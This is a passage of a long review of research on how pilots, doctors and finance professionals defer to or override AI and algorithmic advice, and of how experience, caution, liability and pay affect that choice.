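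The study by Sadler and colleagues also does not show that cautious people check more than bold ones. The same 12 pilots handled both kinds of aircraft, so differences in personality cannot explain why they explored more with one kind than the other. The study did not measure the pilots' general risk tolerance. Even if it had, a correlation among 12 people would have needed to be about 0.58 or higher to be statistically significant.

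### AI assistants in the cockpit

The alerting systems of the 1990s mostly warned pilots of problems. Newer assistants can also compare options and suggest what to do. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested different ways of doing this with 32 professional pilots, who made a series of decisions about where to divert.

One version of the assistant appeared in an emergency and recommended up to three airports. Another highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight but never made a recommendation. A third version combined the two, and a fourth gave the information without AI.

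The researchers worried that a recommendation encourages pilots to start from the machine's answer and look for reasons to accept it. With continuous support, pilots thought more about matters outside the system's limits. They decided faster when the assistant also made recommendations. Quick decisions are valuable in an emergency, but they do not show that pilots caught more of the assistant's mistakes.

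A European project called JARVIS has tested an assistant that follows conversations with air traffic control and helps pilots prepare for landing. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, from the European Union's research information service CORDIS, describes a trial in September and October 2025 in which 21 commercial pilots flew three simulated situations both with and without the assistant. The researchers tracked the pilots' eye movements, which could show directly whether pilots look at other instruments less when they have an assistant. The team was still analyzing the data when CORDIS described the trial. The results should help show how far such an assistant could support flights with one pilot at the controls.

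The newer studies support part of the older account. NASA's diversion experiment confirms that reassuring information from a machine can make pilots check it less. Ranes and colleagues' study of Army aviators also suggests that pilots may still adjust poorly to how often a system fails. But these experiments did not repeat the false-fire test. The nearly universal shutdowns and the phantom memories are findings about older cockpits and do not predict how often a pilot would accept a wrong recommendation from a current AI model.

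### What pilots' associations want

Pilots' representatives want AI to leave the decision with the crew. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a 2025 position paper by ECA and IFALPA, which represent European pilots and airline pilots worldwide, calls for systems that present options and never a fixed outcome. The associations want pilots to see how the system chose the options and how confident it is in them, and to always be able to override it. They want trust in AI to come from certification, training and an accurate understanding of what the system can do, and they reject efforts to promote that trust as a form of branding.

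Their demand for options fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that continuous support helped pilots reason for themselves. Their demand for transparency is harder to reconcile with the diversion experiment, in which pilots verified less when the program displayed more information about its recommendation. Verifying less could be sensible if the program's estimate was reliable, but dangerous if it was misleading. A display that makes checking easier may have a different effect from one that makes checking seem unnecessary.

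ECA and IFALPA also want pilots' control to match their responsibility. They warn that if a pilot shares decisions with an AI system and liability is unclear, people may act to avoid blame instead of choosing the best outcome. The associations have an interest in protecting their members' authority, and their position paper is not evidence of how pilots behave. But the concern is consistent with the finding that pilots who felt accountable for their use of automation checked it more.

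## How experience changes clinicians' use of AI advice

Studies of pilots could not separate flying skill from long exposure to automation. The evidence from medicine is better because researchers have given students, junior doctors and senior doctors the same images with the same advice, some of it wrong. Senior doctors usually do better than juniors when the advice is wrong. Several explanations are possible, and they have different implications for how senior doctors respond to correct advice.

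### What experience could change

An experienced radiologist may give better first answers but be as easily swayed as anyone else when the software disagrees with her. Experience might instead raise her following threshold by making her more confident, so that she keeps her first answer more often, whether or not it is right. Or it might improve her discrimination by helping her recognize wrong advice, so that she rejects more of it and still accepts good advice.

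Suppose a novice reads 60% of scans correctly without help and adopts the software's answer in half of the cases where they disagree. When the software is right, she corrects half of her errors, and her accuracy rises to 80%. When it is wrong, she gives up half of her correct answers, and her accuracy falls to 30%. The table compares her with three hypothetical colleagues, each of whom has gained one thing from experience.

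| Radiologist | Right without help | Adopts right advice when they disagree | Adopts wrong advice when they disagree | Final score, right advice | Final score, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 60% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 80% | 30% |
| Better first answers | 80% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 90% | 40% |
| More confidence | 60% | 1/3 | 1/3 | 73% | 40% |
| Better recognition | 60% | 2/3 | 1/3 | 87% | 40% |

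All three experienced radiologists score 40% when the advice is wrong, although the confident one fails to use much of the software's correct advice. They can be told apart only by their accuracy without the software and their response to correct advice.

### False suggestions on mammograms and brain scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

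| Group | Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were about equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how worrying a mammogram was. On the study's measure of this bias, they averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced group.

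It was reasonable for the inexperienced radiologists to follow the AI's suggestions. At these rates, they would have been correct on about 62% of the set of 40 mammograms, which included some wrong suggestions. Copying every suggestion would have made them correct on 70%, compared with about 71% for the very experienced group. Their beliefs also gave them good reason to defer. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, they typically rated the AI's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10.

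The radiologists never rated the mammograms without AI suggestions, so the results don't show what experience changed. The very experienced group could have been right 72% of the time on their own and adopted the AI's answer in 37% of disagreements, whether or not it was right, which would require no ability to recognize bad advice. Their scores fit equally well if they were right 60% of the time on their own and were much better at recognizing bad advice, adopting the AI's answer in 56% of disagreements when it was right but only 24% when it was wrong.

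The size of the effect is also uncertain. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI's 12 errors in 40 cases are far more than radiologists would meet with systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The very experienced group also had only five members.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries that can burst, on 20 brain scans. The radiologists read each scan once with commercial AI software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On half the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm.

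Without the software, each group of three radiologists was certain in 18 or 19 of 30 judgments that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spots. With the software, this fell to 7 for the inexperienced group and 14 for the moderately experienced group, but stayed at 19 for the very experienced group. The inexperienced group also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these spots with the software, up from 9 without it. The very experienced group recommended 6, down from 8.

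The groups were about equally certain without the software, so better first answers probably don't explain why false marks swayed mainly the novices. The very experienced radiologists may have been more confident or better at recognizing a false mark. Their response to correct marks doesn't show which, because they found 94% of the aneurysms without help and had almost nothing to correct. The novices found 69% alone and 100% with the software. The software both helped and misled the novices most, but each group had only three people, so one unusual radiologist could have caused much of the difference.

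Both experiments mainly concern commission errors. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study of omission errors, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the result shows that a missing alert can lead qualified readers to overlook a cancer, but not how often this happens in practice.

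### Ear infections and the case against stubbornness

The otitis media study by Hedman and colleagues comes closest to separating the possible effects of experience, because participants diagnosed each eardrum before and after seeing the invented AI's suggestion. The researchers used two ratios to describe how people responded when their first answer and the AI's differed in correctness:

$$\text{automation bias ratio} = \frac{\text{right at first, AI wrong, wrong in the end}}{\text{right at first, AI wrong, still right}} = \frac{174}{148} \approx 1.2$$

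$$\text{aversion ratio} = \frac{\text{wrong at first, AI right, still wrong}}{\text{wrong at first, AI right, right in the end}} = \frac{746}{784} \approx 0.95$$

An automation bias ratio of 1 means people gave up half of their right answers that the AI contradicted. An aversion ratio of 1 means they corrected half of the mistakes that the AI could have helped them correct. Lower ratios are better. The table converts each ratio into a percentage.

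| Clinical experience | Participants | Automation bias ratio | Right answers lost after wrong advice | Aversion ratio | Wrong answers corrected after right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 1.4 | 58% | 1.1 | 48% |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 1.2 | 55% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 6 to 10 years | 74 | 1.1 | 52% | 0.75 | 57% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 0.9 | 47% | 0.68 | 60% |

The most experienced doctors changed their minds more often than students when the AI was right and less often when it was wrong, so both the aversion ratio and the automation bias ratio fell. Stubbornness alone would not explain this. Doctors who simply kept more of their first answers would lose fewer right answers, which would lower the automation bias ratio, but they would also correct fewer mistakes, which would raise the aversion ratio.

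A signal detection analysis of these percentages leads to the same conclusion. Discrimination (d′) rose from about −0.27 among students to 0.31 among the most experienced doctors, while the threshold for following advice (c) barely changed, from −0.08 to −0.09. The most experienced doctors were about as willing as the students to follow advice, but were better at judging when to follow it.

They were also the most confident group, yet they corrected more of their mistakes. They rated their confidence without the AI at 4.2 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.7 for doctors with up to five years' experience. Men were more confident than women (4.1 compared with 3.8), but they corrected only about 45% of the mistakes that right advice could have fixed, while women corrected 55%. Men were not significantly more accurate without the AI, and both groups lost the same share of right answers to wrong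 advice. The study does not show that men's greater confidence caused them to use good advice less.

The evidence about right advice is stronger than the evidence about wrong advice. Only three images came with wrong advice, and the most experienced doctors had first diagnosed them correctly in about 57 judgments, so the difference between losing 47% and 58% of right answers could easily be chance. The difference in corrections after right advice is harder to attribute to chance because it rests on several hundred judgments.

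Hedman and colleagues also overstate their findings when they write that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors. On the three images with wrong advice, these doctors' accuracy fell from 56% to 36%, a drop similar to the students' (35% to 17%). An automation bias ratio below 1 means only that the doctors kept more than half of their right answers.

The senior doctors may have been better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice only because they knew more about eardrums. Without AI advice, they were much better than students at diagnosing the three images the AI got wrong, but only slightly better on the others. Years of work are also a rough measure of expertise, since a doctor can practice for a decade and see few infected ears.

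### When experienced doctors reject good advice

In the earlier research that Wolczynski and colleagues reviewed, by contrast, experienced radiologists more often ignored correct advice. An article in Medical Economics likewise reports that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Hedman's results show that this pattern does not always hold, but they do not refute it.

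One explanation is that senior doctors remember worse software. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a study of mammogram readings, reports a senior radiologist's advice that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software and might distrust AI as a result. These doctors would be applying to AI a lesson that was correct for the older software. A student without that experience might accept a new system's advice more readily, without being any better at judging it.

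How easily a doctor can check the advice could matter too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to AI when its answer is harder to verify independently. If the software says an eardrum is bulging, a senior doctor can look again and check. If it gives only a risk score, she may have to choose between trusting it and trusting herself, and her experience might then affect that choice mostly by making her more confident in her own judgment.

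Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, found that emergency doctors at every level of seniority responded to correct AI alerts. They showed 231 doctors in Turkey 20 chest X-rays, some from patients with a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). After giving a first answer on each X-ray, the doctors saw the AI software's markings and chose whether to order a CT scan. Doctors initially overlooked a subtle pneumothorax in 339 cases, and in 211 of these (62%) they ordered a scan after seeing the alert.

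A doctor can order a scan while still believing that the AI is wrong, so ordering one is easier than abandoning a diagnosis. The researchers also included only X-rays that the software read correctly. Their results count against the idea that senior emergency doctors generally ignore alerts, but they don't show whether those doctors would have resisted a false alert.

### Who gains most from AI

Less experienced doctors might gain more from AI because they make more mistakes that it could correct. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, compared readers by experience in 13 studies, and the less experienced improved more in several of them. In one study, 18 readers looked for lung nodules, and AI raised the detection rate of those with less than five years' experience to about the level of those with ten or more. But many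 of the experience groups in the review contained only one reader.

In *The virtual reference radiologist*, AI assistance was likewise most helpful to radiologists with little experience. Overall, though, the radiologists included the right diagnosis among their top three in 188 of 240 readings with the AI and 181 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

A much larger study found no such pattern. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analyzed how 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 conditions on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. The effect of AI on a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 percentage points to a reduction of 1.4. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and experience with AI tools did not predict who would benefit. The accuracy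 of the AI's predictions mattered more.

Weaker radiologists also did not consistently gain more from AI. A radiologist who has bad luck on a set of cases without AI will look weak, and will probably do better on the same cases with AI even if the AI is useless. To avoid this problem, Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's unaided accuracy on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another. When they used the same cases for both, each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring a gain of about 0.36 points, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant with separate cases.

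This statistical problem affects comparisons between people with low and high scores more than comparisons between juniors and seniors, so it is not enough to dismiss the smaller studies of experience. But it is a reason to doubt claims that an employer should give AI to the weakest performers because they improved most in a trial.

Groups that gain equally from advice can also differ in how they use it. In Hedman's study, overall accuracy rose by 10 to 12 percentage points in every experience group. Senior doctors started with fewer mistakes but corrected a larger share of them. A hospital that looked only at improvement would miss the senior doctors' better judgment about when to follow advice.

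If that judgment depends on skill at the task, regular use of AI might weaken it. Sánchez describes a study of how often 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found adenomas, which are precancerous growths in the bowel. In procedures without AI, they found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before their clinics introduced AI detection and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Other changes, such as a different mix of patients, could explain the fall, and the study does not show whether it lasted.

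### Advice from language models

A language model can offer a whole diagnosis with reasons, which is harder to check than a mark on a scan. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using conventional resources, either alone or with GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 scored 92% by itself, so the physicians gained little of its advantage.

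Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have asked GPT-4 poor questions, held on to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial did not test these explanations. If physicians did dismiss correct suggestions, their thresholds for following advice were too high, because the model was much better than they were at these cases.

Physicians can also follow a language model too readily. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors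 into three of the six.

| Outcome | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, reasoning scores on the affected ones fell by about 28 points. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

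The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. Every participant had received the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. It also cannot show whether experience protects physicians, because the researchers randomized the advice and not years of practice.

The two trials are compatible because a physician who struggles to tell good advice from bad can both ignore a strong model's good advice and adopt its errors. Companies have since replaced both models with much stronger ones, so physicians now lose more by ignoring good advice. The stronger models also make fewer errors, so physicians will have less practice at spotting them.

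Some of this susceptibility has little to do with machines. Sánchez cites a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians tended to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while lay people were more likely to adopt it. But physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. Experience may therefore help doctors less if they see the AI's advice first, since they do not yet have a diagnosis to compare it with.

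### Caution and experience

Dratsch, Kim, Hedman and Yu compared doctors by experience but did not measure their tolerance of risk or uncertainty, so their results cannot show whether senior doctors use AI differently because they are more or less cautious. In Pearson's study of chest pain, physicians in the same department differed greatly in how much risk they would accept, which suggests that the question is worth asking.

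Kim's study weakly suggests that fear of missing something does not explain the gap between juniors and seniors. The radiologists overwhelmingly agreed that missing an aneurysm was worse than raising a false alarm, yet the false marks strongly affected only the inexperienced group. But radiologists who agree on which mistake is worse may still differ in risk tolerance, and a study of nine people is too small to tell whether these did.

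A better test would add a questionnaire like Pearson's to a study like Hedman's in which the AI gives many false alarms and many false all-clears. If caution matters, cautious doctors should accept more false alarms and fewer false all-clears than equally skilled colleagues. Hedman's study had only three images with wrong advice (one healthy ear, one acute infection and one ear with fluid behind the eardrum), too few of each to reveal this pattern.

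### Fear of being sued

Doctors have legal reasons both to follow AI advice and to override it. Malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with customary practice, and using AI is not yet customary. As Sánchez explains, a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 article that Sánchez cites. These first claims are too little evidence to show which mistake carries the greater legal risk.

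Some doctors already feel safer following an AI's alarms. Two radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors also become uneasy about such findings, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with the AI.

Legal risk, like caution, can lower a radiologist's threshold for acting. Suppose she normally orders a scan when the chance of an aneurysm is above 10%. If she dismisses a spot the software has marked and misses an aneurysm there, the mark could be used as evidence against her in court. If that makes a miss 49 times as bad for her as a needless scan, her threshold falls to 2%. She will then follow up a mark that she thinks is 95% likely to be false, so she appears to defer to the software even though she doesn't believe it.

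An all-clear may offer less protection, because a doctor who misses a disease might still have to explain why she relied on the software. Fear of litigation could therefore have the same effect as caution, making doctors follow more alarms and fewer all-clears. In the Turkish study, doctors' intention to order CT scans for patients without a pneumothorax rose by 5.7 percentage points after they saw that the AI had marked nothing. This fits the prediction, but the rise could also have occurred because the questions were worded differently before and after doctors saw the AI's markings. Sánchez regards the idea that AI increases defensive testing as plausible but untested.

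In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 cancer-care professionals and one medical AI expert. Participants did not consider accountability a significant barrier to using AI for diagnosis from images. They were also aware of overreliance and less critical review of AI results. People who worry little about blame may still defer too much because checking takes time.

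Experience could make it easier to override an alarm despite the legal risk. The article on negligence claims advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. Half of the false marks in Kim's study were harmless loops in blood vessels. A senior radiologist who recognizes one can record it as her reason for overriding the alarm. A novice with only a vague doubt may find it safer to order the scan.

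## How finance professionals respond to algorithms

A trader who overrules an algorithm may need years to find out whether it is worth following. She learns only whether each trade made money, and good decisions in markets often lose money. Radiologists can get clearer feedback, since a biopsy may show whether they were right to overrule their software.

### Judging an algorithm by its results

Suppose an algorithm predicts each day whether a share will rise or fall, and that wins and losses are the same size. An algorithm that is right 55% of the time would be valuable, but it has an 18% chance of winning 50 or fewer of its first 100 trades. An algorithm that guesses at random has the same chance of winning 55 or more.

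To tell the two apart, the trader needs a rule that wrongly accepts the guessing algorithm only 5% of the time and correctly accepts the good one 80% of the time. The number of trades required is approximately:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.50} + 0.842\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 616$$

On a standard bell curve, 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to 5% and 80%. At one trade a day, 616 trades take about two and a half years, and the market may have changed by then. By the same standard, fewer than 20 scans would be enough to distinguish software that is right 80% of the time from a coin toss.

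How the good algorithm looks also depends on how often the trader reviews its results.

| Trades between reviews | Chance that the 55% algorithm has lost more trades than it won |
|---|---|
| 1 (a day) | 45% |
| 5 (a week) | 41% |
| 21 (a month) | 32% |
| 251 (a year) | 6% |

In the 2015 algorithm aversion experiments, people lost confidence in a model after seeing it err. Haigh and List found that traders bet less when they saw every result. Together, these findings suggest that traders who check an algorithm daily may abandon it too soon, although neither study involved a trading algorithm.

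In *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2022) argue that people are especially likely to avoid algorithms when outcomes are partly random, because even an excellent algorithm will then sometimes be wrong. They let 160 students choose share portfolios themselves or leave the choice to a robo-adviser that always picked the best portfolio given the known odds. In the simplest task, each of two shares was equally likely to pay a dividend or nothing, and students were paid more for taking less risk. Buying one of each earned €1.25 on average, compared with €0.63 for buying two of the same share. It was also at least as likely to earn any given amount or more, so risk tolerance should not have affected the choice.

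The students used the robo-adviser only about 40% of the time. Some chose on behalf of another student, who could later ask them to justify their decisions. They tried harder and did better but used the robo-adviser no more often. Every task involved chance, so the experiment can't show that randomness caused the reluctance. Students who worked out the best portfolio themselves lost nothing by declining help.

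Noisy results don't always make people averse to algorithms. In experiments by Hanaki and colleagues, the students who overpaid for an algorithm's stock forecasts responded mainly to improvements in accuracy and gave little thought to whether these were worth the price.

Lenders cannot easily tell whether a loan officer was right to override a credit rating. *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012) explains that one bad outcome does not prove the officer wrong, and that a bank needs many such cases to detect a bias. Most banks monitor how often their officers override ratings, which is easier but shows only how much the officers defer. Lenders also never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

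### Bankers who saw an AI's risk ratings

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks. The experiment first measured how bankers responded to an AI, and then how customers responded to the resulting advice.

In the first part, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten personal loans that customers might invest in. They saw seven facts about each loan, such as the interest rate and the borrower's income, and the AI used the same seven. The bankers rated the risk of default on a seven-point scale and recommended whether to invest. They then saw the AI's risk rating and answered again. One initial and one final recommendation were drawn at random, and the bankers earned €10 for each of these that was correct.

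| | Before seeing the AI's rating | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that matched the AI's | 58% | 70% |
| Average distance from the AI's risk rating | 1.42 points | 0.93 points |

If no banker moved away from the AI's recommendation, these figures imply that they switched to it in a little under 30% of disagreements. Their final advice still differed from the AI's on 30% of loans, but they may have overruled it less often than that, because they saw only its risk rating and not its recommendation. A banker could accept that a loan was moderately risky and still disagree about whether the interest rate made it worthwhile.

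The bankers' final recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so the bankers may have made the advice slightly worse or not changed its quality. For the second part of the study, the researchers selected ten loans and used the bankers' most common advice on each. This advice differed from the AI's on two loans. The bankers corrected the AI's mistake on one and replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong one on the other, so both sets of advice were right on seven of the ten loans.

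The researchers did not examine whether more cautious bankers deferred more or less. Any difference would have been harder to find because they paid bankers for being right, regardless of how much a customer would gain or lose.

### Customers who received the advice

The second part involved 130 customers at two of the bank's branches. For each of the ten loans, each customer had €100 and decided whether to invest it, once before receiving advice and once after. At least one in ten participants then received the proceeds of one of their decisions, drawn at random.

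The researchers randomly assigned 45 customers to receive the AI's advice and 42 to receive advice from a banker who had used the AI. Another 43 received the same advice as the second group, but the researchers told them only that it came from a banker.

On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79% when it came from a banker with the AI. Across all ten loans, Yang's team estimated that a banker's involvement made customers 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice. The increase was 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for safer ones, but the 9-point increase and the difference between the two increases could each be due to chance.

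The belief that a person and an AI would be more accurate together doesn't seem to explain why customers followed the banker, since those who thought the advice came from a banker alone followed it about as often as those who knew about the AI. In the field experiment, customers with a banker also read that the banker's pay gave no reason to mislead them, while the AI's description included no such assurance.

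An online experiment with 87 people removed these differences by giving everyone the same advice and telling them it was right about 70% of the time. A banker's involvement still made people follow the advice more often, but by only 7 percentage points. Before learning who would advise them, participants had guessed that a banker alone would be right 65% of the time, an AI 69% and a banker with an AI 76%. These guesses did not predict whether they followed the advice. A banker's involvement made people who were less sure of their own decisions feel more secure and comfortable relying on the advice, which partly explained why they followed it more.

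Yang and colleagues also estimated that the banker's involvement raised customers' payoffs by 45%. That figure overstates the benefit in euros, because they analyzed the logarithm of each payoff, which gives great weight to avoiding a total loss. Across all three groups, the average payoff per loan fell from €115 before the advice to €111 after it, though payoffs varied less. The advice may therefore have suited cautious customers better than those willing to take risks.

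The researchers asked customers to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. For each extra point, customers followed the advice about 1 percentage point less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Customers' risk tolerance had at most a modest effect, while putting a banker's name on the advice had a clear one. Adding a human reviewer may make customers more willing to follow a bank's advice even if the reviewer doesn't improve it.

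### When loan officers' overrides help

*Managers versus Machines* (2022) found large differences in how bank managers adjusted a model's preliminary credit ratings on a 15-point scale. The study deliberately did not examine whether the loans defaulted, so it cannot show which managers were right.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested whether such changes help. They worked with a company that supplies credit scores to 428 businesses that sell goods on credit. Half of these businesses, chosen at random, received a slider for raising or lowering the model's recommended credit limit for each customer. They then increased their departures from the model's recommendations by 18% more than the control group did.

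Overall, businesses with the slider had customers who paid more reliably. But the improvement in credit risk came only from private firms with neither public accounts nor social media profiles, about which the model had little information. For other customers, human adjustments made no detectable difference. This suggests that overriding the model helped when people had information it lacked.

Where several businesses competed for the same customer, those with the slider did worse on credit risk but gained more sales. A researcher who measured only defaults would count these overrides as mistakes. But the businesses may have knowingly accepted more risk in return for more sales, while the model predicted only late payment. This is the closest these lending studies come to showing that willingness to take risks affects deference. However, Costello and colleagues could not observe each lender's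 incentives, so they inferred the motive from the competition.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company's AI recommends whether to approve each loan and on what terms. A randomly assigned loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. For loans approved in 2024, the paper compares the actual profit with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned.

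On average, the officers increased profits, mostly by changing the size of the loan. The table shows their approximate contribution in different circumstances, as a share of the money lent.

| Circumstances | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| Officer recorded information that is hard to quantify, such as family support for the borrower | +0.2 to +0.5 percentage points |
| Officer had a possible conflict of interest or was behind colleagues on approvals, or supervision of sales staff was difficult | −0.6 to −1.0 percentage points |
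| Officer showed signs of algorithm aversion or was probably tired | −0.2 to −1.4 percentage points |

The evidence on aversion is indirect. Chen and colleagues treated an officer's request for financial data that the AI had already processed as a sign of aversion, but the officer may simply have been checking. They also treated complex loans as a sign of aversion, although people could do worse on these for other reasons. The sample included only approved loans, so the average does not count any profit that officers lost by turning down good applicants.

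In an earlier study of a large American credit union, *Making Sense of Soft Information*, Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018) also found that relying on soft information led to worse loans when officers were busy or a holiday was near. The same was true when officers had previously worked in sales, so experience in a related job does not necessarily improve judgment.

Telling officers to follow the model more is not always the best response to such findings. In *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Tian Lu described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. They may have been following too much bad advice before, or the encouragement may have helped them identify which advice was bad.

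Some lenders let algorithms approve loans without a loan officer. In a randomized experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found that loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than those approved by people. People matched the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on riskier and more complex ones. The officers were not reviewing the algorithm's recommendations, so the experiment does not show how they would have responded to them.

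### Pay and the decision to override

Pay can lead a loan officer to reject a recommendation that she believes is accurate. Suppose an AI advises against a loan because it estimates a 30% chance of default. An officer who receives a bonus for every approved loan gains from approving it even if the borrower later defaults. If she also loses part of her bonus when a loan defaults, she has a reason to heed the warning.

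Experiments that did not involve AI support the first half of this argument. In a 2015 study at a commercial bank in India, Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper found that loan officers approved more applications, and made worse loans, when they earned more for making more loans.

In July 2024, the Chinese lender began to consider default rates explicitly when evaluating loan officers. After the change, conflicts of interest reduced profits less, and officers' hard-to-quantify information added more. But the signs of aversion and fatigue became more harmful. This may be because officers who feared blame for defaults trusted their own judgment more, even when they were tired or the case was complex.

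The company changed the rules for everyone at once, so something else that happened in 2024 could have caused these differences. The results still suggest that an employer can change how people use AI advice by changing what it rewards. The researchers did not measure the officers' risk tolerance, so the results do not show whether cautious officers respond differently from bold ones.

### Fund managers and their models

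Evidence on fund managers is much thinner. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared hedge funds that follow computerized rules with funds whose managers make the daily decisions. From 1996 to 2014, the two kinds performed about equally well after adjusting for risk. This gives little support to the idea that managers generally do worse than models. But the comparison is between whole funds, so managers who override a good model could still be making its results worse.

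Institutional Investor's *Why Investors Won't Embrace AI* quotes Michael Hintze of the hedge fund CQS, who calls models a good place to begin but not necessarily to finish, and presents his view as an example of algorithm aversion. Costello's results suggest that Hintze could be right when a manager has information the model lacks, but not simply because the manager is experienced.

### Investors who rate themselves as experts

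Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, studied investment expertise and deference to AI among 240 American retail investors (people who invest their own money). Participants ranked three real but unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI based on GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in advance, and it argued for that ranking whatever the participant preferred.

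The table compares the 152 participants who described themselves as beginner or intermediate investors with the 88 who chose "advanced" or "expert". The last column adjusts for the number of outcomes the researchers tested.

| Outcome | Less expert | More expert | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 52.0% | 38.6% | No |
| Average movement toward the AI's ranking (maximum 4) | 1.40 | 0.96 | No |
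| Shift in willingness to invest, toward the AI's first choice and away from its last | 31.7 points | 20.3 points | No |
| Gain in confidence (scale of 0 to 100) | 8.8 points | 4.0 points | Yes |
| How much they felt the AI influenced them (scale of 1 to 7) | 5.14 | 4.29 | Yes |

Less expert participants moved further toward the AI on every measure of behavior, but none of these differences was significant after correction. There is firmer evidence that they felt more influenced and were more confident afterward. More expert participants rated the AI as more ethical and sincere, though they tended to follow it less.

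How the AI presented its case had a larger effect than expertise. When it connected its arguments to participants' circumstances, such as their job or income, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% otherwise. Participants did not rate the personalized AI as significantly more trustworthy or correct.

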